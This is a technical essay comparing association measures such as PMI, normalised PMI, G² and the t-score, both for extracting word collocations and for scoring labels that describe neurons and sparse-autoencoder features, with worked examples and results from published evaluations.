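The link between λ and the balance of precision and recall depends on the probabilities coming from one table of counts, which they don't in CLIP-Dissect. The formula keeps the same structure there, with p(label given neuron) in place of recall and the neuron's share of the layer's total in place of precision. But Oikarinen and Weng compute p(label given neuron) as a product over 28 images, which greatly magnifies small differences in fit.

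Suppose one label is twice as probable as another on each of the 28 images, so the product of its probabilities is 2²⁸ times as large. At λ = 0.6, fit has a weight of 0.4, which gives this label a lead of 0.4 × 28 = 11.2 bits. Specificity has a weight of 0.6, so a label that fits only this neuron gains 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 bits over one that fits all 2,048 neurons in the layer equally well. The label with the better fit therefore scores higher, even if it is completely unspecific.

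With 10 images instead of 28, doubling the probability on every image would be worth only 4 bits, and the specific label would score higher. The same λ can therefore favour general or specific labels depending on the number of exemplar images. CLIP-Dissect's λ of 0.6 isn't comparable with a λ of 0.6 applied to counts, or with MILAN's λ of 0.2, which applies to the probabilities of people's wording.

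### Normalised PMI

Gerlof Bouma proposed normalised PMI in 2009. It divides PMI by the highest value that any feature and label with the same co-occurrence rate could have:

normalised PMI = PMI / −log P(feature and label)

Normalized PMI is 1 if feature and label only ever occur together, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if they never occur together. For "demurrage", the PMI is 9.97 bits and the divisor, the negative log of the co-occurrence rate, is 19.93, so the score is .50. A narrow label has a low co-occurrence rate and therefore a large divisor, which reduces PMI's preference for rare labels. The score does not account for the number of passages used to compute it.

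Role and Nadif tested how much normalising PMI changes the order of word pairs. They counted how often words appeared together in the category names of about a million French Wikipedia articles and dropped words found in fewer than 100 documents, which left 70,922 pairs. Plotting each pair's rank under PMI against its rank under normalised PMI gave nearly a straight line, so normalising had barely changed the order. Switching from normalised to cubed PMI changed it greatly. Squared and cubed PMI both put the 500 most frequent pairs near the top, while normalised PMI scattered them more widely.

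Role and Nadif also use their two example pairs to criticise normalised PMI. "Champignon" and "basidiomycota" score .92, and "chanson" and "single", which occur together about nine times as often, score .91. Because the rarer pair still ranks first, they conclude that normalised PMI failed to correct the bias. This seems too harsh, since normalising reduced the rarer pair's lead from 29% to about 1%. The two pairs are about equally good matches, so nearly equal scores are reasonable.

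The experiment with 70,922 pairs is stronger evidence, but it ranks pairs with different words all together, whereas labelling ranks the candidates for one feature at a time. For one feature, normalised PMI can do more. Write n for a label's normalised PMI. A small percentage change in recall then affects the score n times as much as the same percentage change in precision. Near that score, normalised PMI therefore acts like weighted PMI with

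λ = 1 / (1 + n)

For a good label with n = .84, λ is .54, close to squared PMI, while for a weak one with n = .2, λ is .83, much nearer to plain PMI. A large collection of word pairs probably contains many weak associations, which may partly explain why normalising made so little difference there. When a feature has at least one good candidate, normalised PMI should protect fairly well against labels that are much too narrow.

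Normalising PMI gives all perfect labels the same score, but the scores of imperfect labels still depend on how common the feature is. A fixed threshold is therefore stricter for common features than for rare ones. For example, if a label and its feature each occur on 10% of the probe set, they must share 56% of their inputs to score .6. If each occurs on 0.1%, they need to share only 18%.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use normalised PMI for a related task, finding surprising correlations in collections of text. They compute it for every pair of SAE features, based on whether each is active anywhere in a document. They keep pairs that score high (their example threshold is .6) but have labels with dissimilar meanings, so that "dog" and "pet" don't count as a discovery.

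To test this, they hid 10 documents with artificial correlations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the correlations, while a language model that read the documents in batches found them only some of the time, depending on their order.

Normalised PMI suits such a search because a person looks through the results, but it does not correct for one-off coincidences. If two features are active only in the same single document, their score is 1, the maximum. In a collection of 1,000 documents, two features that are each active in one document have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing it by coincidence, and an SAE with 65,536 features could contain many pairs that do. A minimum count would remove them.

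### Scores that grow with the evidence

Other association measures lean towards frequent labels. The main ones are

G² = 2N × averaged mutual information in nats

t-score = (O − E) / √O

PMI × count = O × log₂ (O / E)

G² is the log-likelihood ratio that Dunning proposed as a significance test. Since N is the same for all the labels, G² ranks them in the same order as averaged mutual information, and Hoang and colleagues list the two as rank equivalent. They also rewrite averaged mutual information as a sum of PMIs, each multiplied by its count, to show why it depends so heavily on frequency. The t-score divides the surplus of co-occurrences by a rough estimate of its random variation. PMI × count, which Evert calls local-MI, gives 3,086 for "formal writing", 6,915 for "legal documents", 177 for "maritime salvage law" and 10 for "demurrage".

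*Using Fisher's Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams* (2021) distinguishes measures based on hypothesis tests from measures of effect size, such as PMI. An effect size describes how strong an association is, while a test statistic also depends on the amount of evidence, so it grows with sample size. If the probe set doubles and all proportions stay the same, PMI doesn't change, but G² and PMI × count double, and the t-score rises by a factor of 1.41.

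This growth makes G² values hard to interpret, although it doesn't affect the ranking of one feature's labels, because every label's score grows by the same factor. With a probe set 100 times larger, "demurrage" would have a G² of about 1,380, nearly six times what "maritime salvage law" has now, without describing the feature any better. If the probe set kept growing, almost any label would eventually pass a fixed threshold on G².

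Very different associations can also have the same G². "Maritime salvage law" has a G² of 236 because it coincides with the feature on 18 passages, 900 times as many as expected by chance. Suppose a label such as "past tense" applies to half of all passages and to 738 of the feature's 1,000. That is only 1.5 times as many as expected, but its G² is also about 236. Their PMIs are 9.81 and 0.56 bits. G² alone therefore doesn't distinguish a strong association seen in few passages from a weak one seen in many.

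Of these scores, the t-score favours common labels most strongly. When the expected count is small, it is approximately the square root of the co-occurrence count, so a label's precision barely affects it. "Legal documents" scores 28.2, only slightly more than the 27.6 for "formal writing". If "formal writing" applied to 990 of the active passages instead of 950, it would score 28.3 and rank first, even though the feature would still be inactive on 99% of formal writing.

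Evert's lists for "bucket" show these tendencies in real text. Simple log-likelihood is a version of G² that uses only the cell where both words are present.

| Rank | PMI, minimum count of 5 | Simple log-likelihood | t-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | single-record | water | a |
| 2 | randomize | a | water |
| 3 | slop | spade | and |
| 4 | spade | plastic | with |
| 5 | mop | size | of |

"The" ranks sixth by t-score, although it occurs near "bucket" only about 1.4 times as often as expected. "Spade" occurs there about 680 times as often as expected but isn't in the t-score's top ten. Simple log-likelihood gives the most sensible list of the three, but even it ranks "a" second. A lexicographer would skip the function words, and a labelling program could leave them off its list of candidates. It would be harder to exclude every label like "formal writing", since a broad label is right for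 some features.

### Using one repair of each kind

Scores that depend only on shares give less protection against one-off labels when the feature is rare. A label that applies to a single passage, on which the feature is active, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/F. The product is .001 for the shipping feature, too low to beat any reasonable label, but .2 for a feature that fires on only five passages.

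Suppose another label for this rare feature applies to 40 passages, including four of the five. Its precision is .1 and its recall is .8, so their product is .08, and the one-off label scores higher on squared PMI. The one-off label also scores higher on normalised PMI, by .88 to .80. The label with four matches scores higher on G², by 76 to 25, because G² takes the amount of evidence into account. Four matches out of five are arguably a much better basis for a label than one.

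In *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence*, Damani (2013) builds a requirement for significant co-occurrence into PMI itself. One can also filter and rank separately, first removing labels with too little evidence and then ranking the rest by a score that gives recall some weight. Fisher's exact test with a Bonferroni correction for 20,000 labels requires a p-value below .0000025. The one-off label for the rare feature has a p-value of .000005, so it fails, while the label with four matches passes easily and ranks first. For the shipping feature, "demurrage" fails the test, and "legal documents" then has the highest squared PMI of the other three labels.

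## What comparisons on word collocations found

The shipping feature is an easy test for these scores because it has only four candidate labels. Linguists have tested most of the scores on thousands of word pairs that people had marked as collocations or non-collocations. PMI ranked near the top in some comparisons and near the bottom in others. Its rank seems to depend mainly on how rare the candidate pairs are and on what kind of word combination counts as a collocation.

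### How linguists test a measure

The usual experiment has four steps:

1. A program extracts candidate pairs from a corpus, often of a single grammatical type, such as an adjective followed by a noun.
2. People mark each candidate as a true collocation or not, or a program looks it up in dictionaries.
3. Each association measure ranks all the candidates.
4. The researchers go down each ranking and calculate the hit rate, which is the share of candidates so far that are true collocations.

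Linguists call the hit rate of a ranking "precision", which is a different measure from the precision of a label. Many studies summarize a ranking by its average precision, the mean of the hit rates at each true collocation. Pecina (2008), in *Lexical Association Measures*, illustrates this with 16 Czech word pairs ranked by PMI. The top four are all true collocations, including the Czech for "Red Cross" and "iron curtain", so the hit rate at each is 1. The fifth, "author of the book", isn't a collocation. The other four true collocations are sixth, seventh, ninth and eleventh, with hit rates of .83, .86, .78 and .73. The average precision, the mean of all eight hit rates, is .90. In a long list, a random order has an average precision about equal to the share of candidates that are true collocations.

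Many early studies judged only the top 50 or 100 pairs for each measure. Evert and Krenn (2001), in *Methods for the Qualitative Evaluation of Lexical Association Measures*, argue that this is unreliable because hit rates fluctuate in the first few percent of a ranking, and two measures can look equally good at one cutoff but differ clearly over the full list. A better method is to judge every candidate above a minimum count in advance, which also lets researchers add new measures later without more judging.

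### PMI's worst and best results

Evert and Krenn used two sets of candidate German collocations. One had 4,652 adjective–noun pairs from law texts, 15.8% of which were true collocations. The other had 14,654 combinations of a prepositional phrase and a verb from a newspaper, 6.4% of which were true collocations. The table gives hit rates for the adjective–noun pairs.

| Measure | Top 100 | Top 500 |
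|---|---|---|
| G² | 65.0% | 42.8% |
| t-score | 57.0% | 42.0% |
| Co-occurrence count | 51.0% | 41.2% |
| Pearson's X² | 36.0% | 34.0% |
| PMI | 23.0% | 23.0% |

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) did only slightly better than picking word pairs at random, and much worse than counting how often each pair occurs. On the prepositional phrases, the t-score did best overall, and plain counts did about as well as G² or better.

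Pecina compared 82 measures and found almost the reverse on Czech. Three linguists marked the candidates, all of which occurred more than five times. The next table shows where some familiar measures ranked among the 82 on two of the Czech sets and on a Swedish set. The first Czech set has 12,232 grammatically linked pairs from 1.5 million words of text, and the second has 9,868 adjacent pairs with counts from 242 million words. The Swedish set has 17,027 verb-noun combinations from 20 million words.

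| Measure | Czech, small corpus | Czech, large corpus | Swedish, all pairs | Swedish, more than five occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 16 | 2 | 63 | 47 |
| Squared PMI | 11 | 15 | 48 | 22 |
| Pearson's X² | 7 | 14 | 80 | 27 |
| G² | 49 | 58 | 10 | 9 |
| t-score | 70 | 73 | 3 | 3 |
| Co-occurrence count | 80 | 70 | 7 | 17 |

Small differences in rank mean little, since the top 16 measures on the first Czech set are nearly all statistically tied, but the large differences are real. The t-score has an average precision of .25 on that set, compared with .21 for a random order and .67 for the best measure. The unigram subtuple measure, an odds ratio with a deduction for small counts, ranks first on the large Czech corpus. It is practically tied with PMI there at .80, but ranks 74th on the full Swedish set.

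The difference probably comes largely from the kind of collocation in each set. The Czech linguists accepted names, technical terms and idioms as well as stock phrases. Many of these, like "iron curtain", contain at least one fairly uncommon word, which raises their PMI. Nearly all the true Swedish collocations are support-verb constructions, the equivalents of "take a decision", in which the verb is very common and adds little meaning. PMI divides by the frequency of both words, so the common verb lowers the score. But the two sets also differ in language, corpus size and how candidates were selected, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

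English results complicate this explanation. *A Re-examination of Lexical Association Measures*, by Hoang, Kim and Kan, ranked 513 candidates that each occurred at least six times in a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Of these, 413 combined a verb with a particle, as in "bolster up", and 100 combined a light verb such as "make" or "give" with a noun. About 28% of the candidates were true collocations. PMI had an average precision of .515, compared with .272 for PMI × count and .175 for plain counts, which is well below what a random order would give. Particles like "up" follow many verbs, so a high count is weak evidence that the two words belong together.

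Hoang and colleagues also found that strengthening PMI's bias toward rarity improved the results. The best exponent for powers of PMI, .32, gives recall a negative weight and raised average precision to .544. Dividing PMI by a weighted average of the two words' frequencies, a different correction from Bouma's normalised PMI, raised average precision to .588. They chose these settings on the same candidates they used for scoring, so the gains are probably somewhat exaggerated.

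The results for the English light-verb candidates are the hardest to reconcile with the Swedish results, because the phrases are of much the same kind. PMI scored .566 on the English candidates and PMI × count only .393. One difference is that the English candidates all contain one of seven light verbs, so a measure gains nothing by favouring pairs with common verbs. This can't be the whole explanation, because a significance measure still came first in a German test by Pecina that was restricted to 16 light verbs. Chance may also have affected the English result, since there were only 100 candidates.

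Wermter and Hahn (2006), in *You Can't Beat Frequency (Unless You Use Linguistic Knowledge)*, conclude that purely statistical measures are virtually no better than counting. They ranked 8,644 German combinations of a prepositional phrase and a verb by count and by t-score. Ranking by count left 275 true collocations in the lower half of the list. The t-score moved only 31 of these into the upper half and moved about as many others down.

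This conclusion is too broad. The t-score was the only standard measure Wermter and Hahn tested, and it follows the count so closely that the two rankings were bound to be similar. PMI gives a very different ranking from plain counts, though not necessarily a better one. Wermter and Hahn do show that other kinds of evidence can help. A score based on how freely writers add words to a phrase moved 56% of the 275 into the upper half.

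### Rare candidates and minimum counts

Evert and Krenn ranked rare and frequent candidates separately to test whether rare pairs caused PMI's poor results on German. PMI was still the worst of the five measures over the first half of the 1,280 most frequent adjective–noun pairs, so rare pairs do not explain its poor results. On the 3,372 rarest pairs, all the measures except plain counts did about equally well.

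Their explanation is that rare pairs have a lower base rate of true collocations than frequent ones, whichever measure ranks them, and PMI puts more rare pairs at the top of the combined list. A measure can therefore sort rare pairs at least as well as other measures do and still have a much lower hit rate overall.

Association measures are nearly useless for finding true collocations among the rarest pairs. Evert and Krenn had left out 6,435 adjective–noun pairs that occurred once, and 279,880 prepositional combinations that occurred once or twice. They estimated from random samples that 3.2% of these adjective–noun pairs and 0.6% of these prepositional combinations were true collocations. The prepositional group is so large that it could contain as many as 4,200 true collocations, compared with 939 among the more frequent candidates. But even among the 10,000 prepositional combinations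 that each measure ranked highest, the best hit rate was well below the 6.4% that random selection gives among the more frequent candidates. A minimum count therefore discards many true collocations, but hardly any that a measure would have found.

A minimum count can substantially change the order of the measures. In Pecina's Swedish results, removing pairs with five or fewer occurrences moved X² from 80th to 27th and PMI from 63rd to 47th, while the t-score stayed third. PMI was still far from the top, as one would expect if the cutoff removed small-count error but not the preference for rare words.

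PMI also improves with more text. Two of the Czech sets contain almost the same adjacent pairs with the same judgements, but their counts come from corpora of 1.5 million and 242 million words. No measure had an average precision above .75 on the small corpus, but PMI reached .80 on the large one. The t-score, which is less sensitive to small counts, remained near the bottom of the ranking.

*Association measures for collocation extraction* (2024) divides 16 measures into two groups. PMI, the z-score and Dice (which is equivalent to F1) were better at finding low-frequency collocations in short lists. The t-score, G² and PMI × count were better at finding high-frequency ones, and most of them overtook the first group as the lists got longer. This is compatible with the German finding that the measures hardly differ on rare pairs, because a measure that lists mostly rare pairs will find more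 rare collocations even if it is no better at distinguishing them from other rare pairs.

Deng and Liu (2022), in *A Multi-dimensional Comparison*, varied the conditions more systematically, testing seven measures on three types of collocation, five genres and seven corpus sizes. G² and cubed PMI were consistently better than the other five, but Deng and Liu concluded that no single measure may be adequate for every type, genre and size. G² and cubed PMI both give co-occurrence more weight than PMI does, but they follow the raw count less closely than the t-score does.

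### What counts as a true collocation

Even trained judges often disagree about what a collocation is. Pecina's three linguists worked from the same definition but were unanimous on only 70% of the candidates. In the first Czech set of 12,232 pairs, two of them both accepted 2,987, and each accepted more than 1,000 that the other rejected. If a vote from either had been enough, 42% of the candidates would have counted as true collocations. Requiring both votes would have reduced that to 24%, and the actual rule, which required all three linguists to agree, gave 21%. Evert and Krenn required only one vote for their adjective–noun pairs, so the two studies don't measure quite the same thing.

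The best measure can also depend on the type of collocation. Pecina ranked German prepositional phrases with 16 light verbs twice, once counting support-verb constructions as correct and once counting figurative expressions. A significance score based on the Poisson distribution did best for support-verb constructions, and the t-score did best for figurative expressions. Krenn (2000), in *Empirical Implications on Lexical Association Measures*, had already found that the differences between measures depend on the class of collocation and on whether the test includes low-frequency data.

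The 2024 comparison looked candidates up in dictionaries, which avoids disagreement between judges but has its own bias. Lexicographers have used association scores to find word combinations since Church and Hanks, so a dictionary may partly reflect the measures it is used to test.

### Combining measures

Because no measure is best in every case, Pecina also trained classifiers that combine all 82 measures. The best was a neural network with five hidden units, trained on five sixths of the candidates and tested on the rest. The table gives average precision.

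| Candidates | Random order | Best single measure | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech, linked pairs, small corpus | .21 | .67 | .81 |
| Czech, adjacent pairs, small corpus | .23 | .75 | .84 |
| Czech, adjacent pairs, large corpus | .23 | .80 | .86 |
| Swedish, all pairs | .08 | .19 | .36 |

The network doesn't need all 82 measures. On the first Czech set, 13 of them gave .80. Three of the 13 were barely better than random on their own, but removing them lowered the result to .77. These three use the words that appear around a pair, which the two-by-two table doesn't contain.

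The network reached 90% of its best result with only 5% of the training data, or about 440 marked candidates, and 95% with 15% of the data.

Combining measures doesn't always help. On 1,213 German adjective–noun pairs, the best combination scored .61 and the best single measure scored .63. On the large Czech corpus, logistic regression, which weights and adds the scores, reached .75, below the best single measure's .80.

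### What speakers respond to

Experiments on language processing suggest that PMI captures something experienced speakers know. Ellis, Simpson-Vlach and Maynard (2008), in *Formulaic Language in Native and Second Language Speakers*, tested how well people process phrases from academic English. Native speakers' performance depended mainly on a phrase's mutual information, while advanced learners' performance depended mainly on its frequency. A plausible reason is that native speakers have met even fairly rare phrases often enough to learn which words go together.

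This is some support for using PMI to find phrases that a dictionary should list, but much weaker support for using it to choose labels, since a phrase can be easy to process without describing anything well.

### Applying the findings to feature labels

Like candidate word pairs, candidate labels are numerous, mostly wrong, and very uneven in frequency. In the German data, 58% of adjective–noun pairs and 80% of prepositional combinations occurred only once, and labels that come from text should have a similarly long tail. The case for a minimum count therefore applies to labels too, since it rests only on how little can be learned from one or two co-occurrences.

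The ranking of the measures is much less likely to carry over to feature labels. These studies put pairs with many different words into one list, whereas a labelling program compares labels for one feature at a time. In a mixed list, a measure can do well by giving higher scores to words that tend to form collocations, but this doesn't help to rank the labels of a single feature.

The good results for plain co-occurrence counts almost certainly don't apply to feature labelling. The collocation studies first select pairs of a suitable grammatical type, which removes most pairs that are frequent for uninteresting reasons, such as those containing function words. Labelling has no equivalent filter. The label with the highest count is the one with the highest recall, so a label like "text" would score highest for every feature of a language model.

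PMI's good results on collocations are also a poor guide to how well it scores feature labels, because one label can be a narrower version of another. A word can have many correct partners, so "strong tea" and "strong coffee" are both collocations. When PMI scores "communes" above "chambre" as a match for "house", a collocation judge would accept the result, because "House of Commons" is a collocation. But "Commons" would be a badly incomplete label for a feature that responds to "house". In collocation tests, a measure gets credit for finding a strong association and loses nothing for missing a broader one, so these tests can't reveal the main harm that PMI's bias toward rarity does to labels.

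Another difference is that a word is either in a sentence or not, while a feature's activation is a matter of degree. Changing the threshold for "active" can change which label scores higher. Suppose a stricter threshold leaves only the 100 passages that activate the shipping feature most strongly, of which 60 are legal documents and 18 are about maritime salvage law. The product of precision and recall is then .162 for "maritime salvage law" and .018 for "legal documents", so squared PMI now gives the narrower label the higher score. G² is still higher for "legal documents", at 613 compared with 322. A measure that works well on full counts may therefore do worse on a small exemplar set.

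Word counts are also nearly exact, but a person or a model usually has to judge whether a label applies. Suppose a judge wrongly applies each label to 0.1% of the passages it doesn't fit. "Maritime salvage law" then appears to apply to about 1,020 passages instead of 20, and its precision drops from .90 to .02, while the precision of "legal documents" drops only from .40 to .27. PMI now ranks "legal documents" first, by 8.1 bits to 4.2, so random errors can cancel or even reverse the preference for rare labels. Errors related to the feature have the opposite effect. A judge that mistakes other shipping passages for salvage law will err mostly where the feature is active, which keeps the label's precision high and raises its recall.

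Finally, a feature may have no correct label, perhaps because it responds to several unrelated things. Average precision measures only the order of the candidates, and Pecina says there is no principled way to find the best cutoff. A labelling program that always returns the top candidate needs some other way to detect that none of them is good enough. Evert and Krenn estimated the number of true collocations among hundreds of thousands of rare candidates by judging fewer than 1,000 of them. Researchers could similarly estimate how many features have no correct label by judging a random sample.

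The results on combining measures seem more promising for labels. Instead of relying on a fixed λ, a classifier could learn from a few hundred judged labels how much weight to give to precision, recall and the amount of evidence. The domain experts' annotations of 722 features suggest that collecting this many judgements is feasible, although the classifier would also need examples of wrong labels, including ones that are slightly too broad or too narrow. The classifier would probably need retraining for each kind of network. Evert and Krenn (2005) warn that results from one collocation experiment don't easily generalise to another setting, and recommend testing measures under conditions as close as possible to their intended use, which for feature labels means testing on real neurons and features.

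## What tests on neurons and features found

In June 2025, Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores in the broadest test on real neurons. Precision did no better than chance at detecting labels that were too specific, and recall never detected labels that were too general. Weighted PMI did well on some sets of neurons and failed completely on others, apparently because of the choice of λ.

### Deleting and adding labels

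Their framework reduces an evaluation to two lists, one recording how strongly the feature responds to each input and the other whether the label applies to it. A score is any formula that compares the two lists. Nearly all the evaluations in 19 earlier studies fit this pattern, including some that look different. In the most common human study, for example, raters see the images that activate a neuron most and judge whether a label fits them. The share of these images that the label fits is recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score for a neuron that fires only on pets.

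The pets example led to two tests, both of which start from a correct label:

- **Missing labels:** remove the label at random from half of the inputs to which it applies, which makes it too specific, like "dog" for the pets neuron.
- **Extra labels:** add the label to random other inputs until it applies to twice as many, which makes it too general, like "animal".

A reliable score should fall both times. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled each score to a range of 0 to 1 and counted only falls of more than 0.001. They used eight sets of neurons from image classifiers, detectors of bird attributes and two GPT-2 language models, plus an idealised neuron that fires exactly when its label applies. To pass, a score had to fall in more than 90% of cases in every test. The table gives the share of cases in which selected scores fell.

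| Score | Missing labels, real | Missing labels, idealised | Extra labels, real | Extra labels, idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 60% | 70.4% | 69.7% |
| Weighted PMI | 95.9% | 100% | 58.8% | 100% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
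| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

Only the last five passed. (The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision and recall over every possible cutoff for saying that a label applies.)

Removing labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so on real neurons precision rises about as often as it falls. On the idealised neuron it stays at exactly 1. Plain PMI calculated from counts ranks a feature's labels by precision, so it would also fail the missing-labels test. Weighted PMI passes because Oikarinen and colleagues used a different formula.

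### What decides whether weighted PMI passes

The formula they tested is

the sum over active inputs of [ log p(label applies to this input) − λ log label frequency ]

PMI from counts takes a single logarithm of the share of active inputs that have the label. This version adds up a logarithm for every active input, much as CLIP-Dissect multiplies probabilities over images. An active input without the label has a probability of zero, which has no finite logarithm, so a program must substitute a small number. Using 10⁻⁸ with λ = 1 reproduces the ratio between the published results of the two idealised tests, though other combinations would too. With these values, each active input without the label lowers the score by 26.6 bits.

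This changes the ranking of the labels for the shipping feature.

| Label | PMI from counts (bits) | Tested formula (bits per active input) |
|---|---|---|
| "formal writing" | 3.25 | 2.0 |
| "legal documents" | 8.64 | 3.7 |
| "maritime salvage law" | 9.81 | −10.5 |
| "demurrage" | 9.97 | −6.6 |

The good label now ranks first, and the far too general one ranks second. So the result for weighted PMI in these tests is weak evidence about PMI computed from counts.

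For the idealised neuron, deleting half the labels removes an average of 13.3 bits per active input from weighted PMI, while the lower label frequency adds back only one bit at λ = 1. Doubling the labels lowers the score by one bit. The published rescaled scores fall by .359 for missing labels and .029 for extra ones, whereas intersection over union falls by .5 in both cases. Weighted PMI therefore passes both idealised tests, but it is about 12 times as sensitive to missing labels as to extra ones, which still biases it towards general labels.

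If λ is zero, the formula does not penalize extra labels, and it ranks yes-or-no labels exactly as recall does. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that poor settings, especially a small λ, caused the failures on real neurons, and the results for each set of neurons support this.

| Neurons | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Object classifier (ViT-B/16), output layer | 95.9% | 99.7% |
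| Object classifier (ResNet-50), hidden layer | 86.6% | 100% |
| Scene classifier (ResNet-18), output layer | 95.7% | 0% |
| Scene classifier (ResNet-18), hidden layer | 91.2% | 100% |
| Bird attributes, purpose-trained network | 100% | 91.6% |
| Bird attributes, detectors added to CLIP | 100% | 79.4% |
| GPT-2 small, output layer | 98.1% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL, output layer | 99.6% | 0% |

The scores for extra labels average 58.8%, but three are complete failures at 0% and the other five are 79% or more. If λ were zero or very close to it, we would expect a score of exactly 0%.

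For output neurons and bird attributes, Oikarinen and colleagues chose the settings, including the low λ, that best identified the correct labels for a random 5% of the neurons. In ImageNet, the collection of object photographs they used, each class covers 0.1% of the images. The term with λ is therefore the same for every class and can't change their ranking, so this procedure gives no basis for choosing one λ over another.

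An appendix provides a check on this explanation. When the ViT-B/16 set contains only the 1,000 neurons for single classes, weighted PMI gets 0% on the extra-labels test. It gets 99.7% on the set in the table, which also includes 400 neurons for broader categories, which vary in frequency. The scene classes are about equally common too, which probably explains the 0% for that output layer. GPT-2's tokens do vary in frequency, but recall alone already identified the right token almost perfectly, so a penalty for common labels could improve little.

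The weaker results for bird attributes probably have another cause, the high frequency of these labels. Suppose a label applies to 20% of images and to 60% of those that activate a neuron. Adding the label to random images until its frequency doubles would give it to a quarter of the images that lacked it, including another 10% of the active images. Each of those active images adds 26.6 bits, so the score rises by 2.7 bits per active image, more than the one bit that the higher label frequency subtracts.

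Oikarinen and colleagues recommend against using weighted PMI in practice because good settings are hard to find. For example, someone who tunes λ on balanced classes, which are all equally common, could end up with a score equivalent to recall and not notice the problem until they score labels that differ in generality.

### Rare features and biased samples

Most of the other failures occur because positive inputs are far rarer than negative ones. If a feature fires on 1,000 of a million passages, a label twice as broad as it should be is wrong about only 1,000 passages, so its accuracy falls from 1 to .999. The next table shows how much several scores fall for the idealised neuron at different firing rates.

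| Score | Test | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection over union | Extra labels | .500 | .500 | .500 | .497 |
| Correlation | Extra labels | .167 | .148 | .147 | .146 |
| Accuracy | Extra labels | .100 | .010 | .001 | .0001 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | Extra labels | .029 | .003 | .0002 | .0000 |
| Inverse AUC | Missing labels | .026 | .003 | .0003 | .0000 |
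| Mean activation difference | Missing labels | .035 | .003 | .0003 | .0000 |

Inverse AUC is the probability that a random input with the label activates the feature more than a random input without it. Mean activation difference compares the average activation of inputs with the label to that of inputs without it. When a rare feature's label loses half of its inputs, those inputs join a huge group of inactive inputs and barely change that group's average.

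Precision and recall fail at every firing rate, so imbalance doesn't explain their failures. PMI computed from counts would also fail the missing-labels test at any firing rate. A more balanced probe set would therefore fix accuracy's failures but not PMI's.

Correlation passes both tests on the full probe set but fails on a top-and-random sample, which several studies of language models have used. The version in the table takes 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activate a feature most and 25 at random. On real neurons, correlation on this sample detected extra labels only 60.3% of the time. Sampling this way saves a lot of labelling, but it leaves out nearly all the inputs that could show that a label is too general, so correlation behaves more like recall.

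For the idealised neuron, a doubled label can lose points only if the 25 random inputs include at least one that the label wrongly covers. At a firing rate of 0.1%, the chance of this is 1 − .999²⁵, or 2.5%, close to the measured detection rate of 2.7%. At 1%, the chance is 22.2% and the measured rate was 22.6%. A 90% chance of catching the error would require about 2,300 random inputs at a firing rate of 0.1%, and about 23,000 at 0.01%, which is still more frequent than a typical SAE feature. A label like "stop" could therefore score well for a feature that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop".

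Oversampling the strongest activations is fine if the calculation corrects for it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) were more likely to pick images that activated the neuron strongly and that an image-text model scored as fitting the label. They gave each image less weight the more likely it was to be picked. This method estimated the correlation with about a thirtieth of the ratings that uniform sampling needed.

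### Real categories in place of random ones

No one would offer a random half of the pets as a label. To see whether such unrealistic labels affected the results, Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ViT-B/16 with categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific. They replaced the correct label with its largest subcategory in the missing-labels test and with the smallest category that contains it in the extra-labels test.

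| Score | Missing labels, random | Missing labels, real subcategory | Extra labels, random | Extra labels, real broader category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 44.2% | 43.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Recall | 96.3% | 92.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99.5% | 97.4% | 0% | 64.5% |
| Intersection over union | 96.8% | 91.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

They describe the results as essentially identical. That is a fair description of which scores pass, but balanced accuracy rises from 0% to 64.5%, probably because a real broader category often covers far more than twice as many images. Random doubling can therefore exaggerate how insensitive a score is to the errors that labelling methods make.

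The test on real neurons may understate how often precision fails. When the largest subcategory replaced the correct label, precision did not fall noticeably for 56% of the neurons. A labelling program can also consider smaller subcategories, so a search through many narrow candidates by precision or plain PMI should choose a label that is too narrow much more often than this.

Neither version of the tests covers labels that overlap with the correct one without containing it or fitting inside it. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real errors are close to one of the two types they tested. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, "cats" is too narrow. But a label can easily be too narrow in one respect and too broad in another, like "contracts" for the shipping feature, and the tests don't show how the two errors weigh against each other in a score.

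### Neurons whose function is known

In another experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues compared correct labels with wrong ones, using neurons with a known function, such as the output neuron for a particular class. For each of ten combinations of network and data, they scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label, ranked all the pairs together by score, and measured how near the top the correct pairs were. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets close to 0.

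| Score | Average result | Average rank among 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | .877 | 1.6 |
| Cosine similarity | .867 | 2.3 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | .841 | 3.9 |
| F1 or intersection over union | .814 | 6.7 |
| Precision | .804 | 7.9 |
| Weighted PMI | .800 | 7.3 |
| Recall | .672 | 11.3 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | .661 | 10.7 |

Weighted PMI scores well below correlation, but most of the gap may come from its use of a threshold rather than from mutual information. F1, which passed both of the earlier tests, scores only .014 higher than weighted PMI. Both metrics treat a neuron as either active or inactive, while correlation uses the full range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues think that the threshold discards valuable information and that no single threshold suits every neuron.

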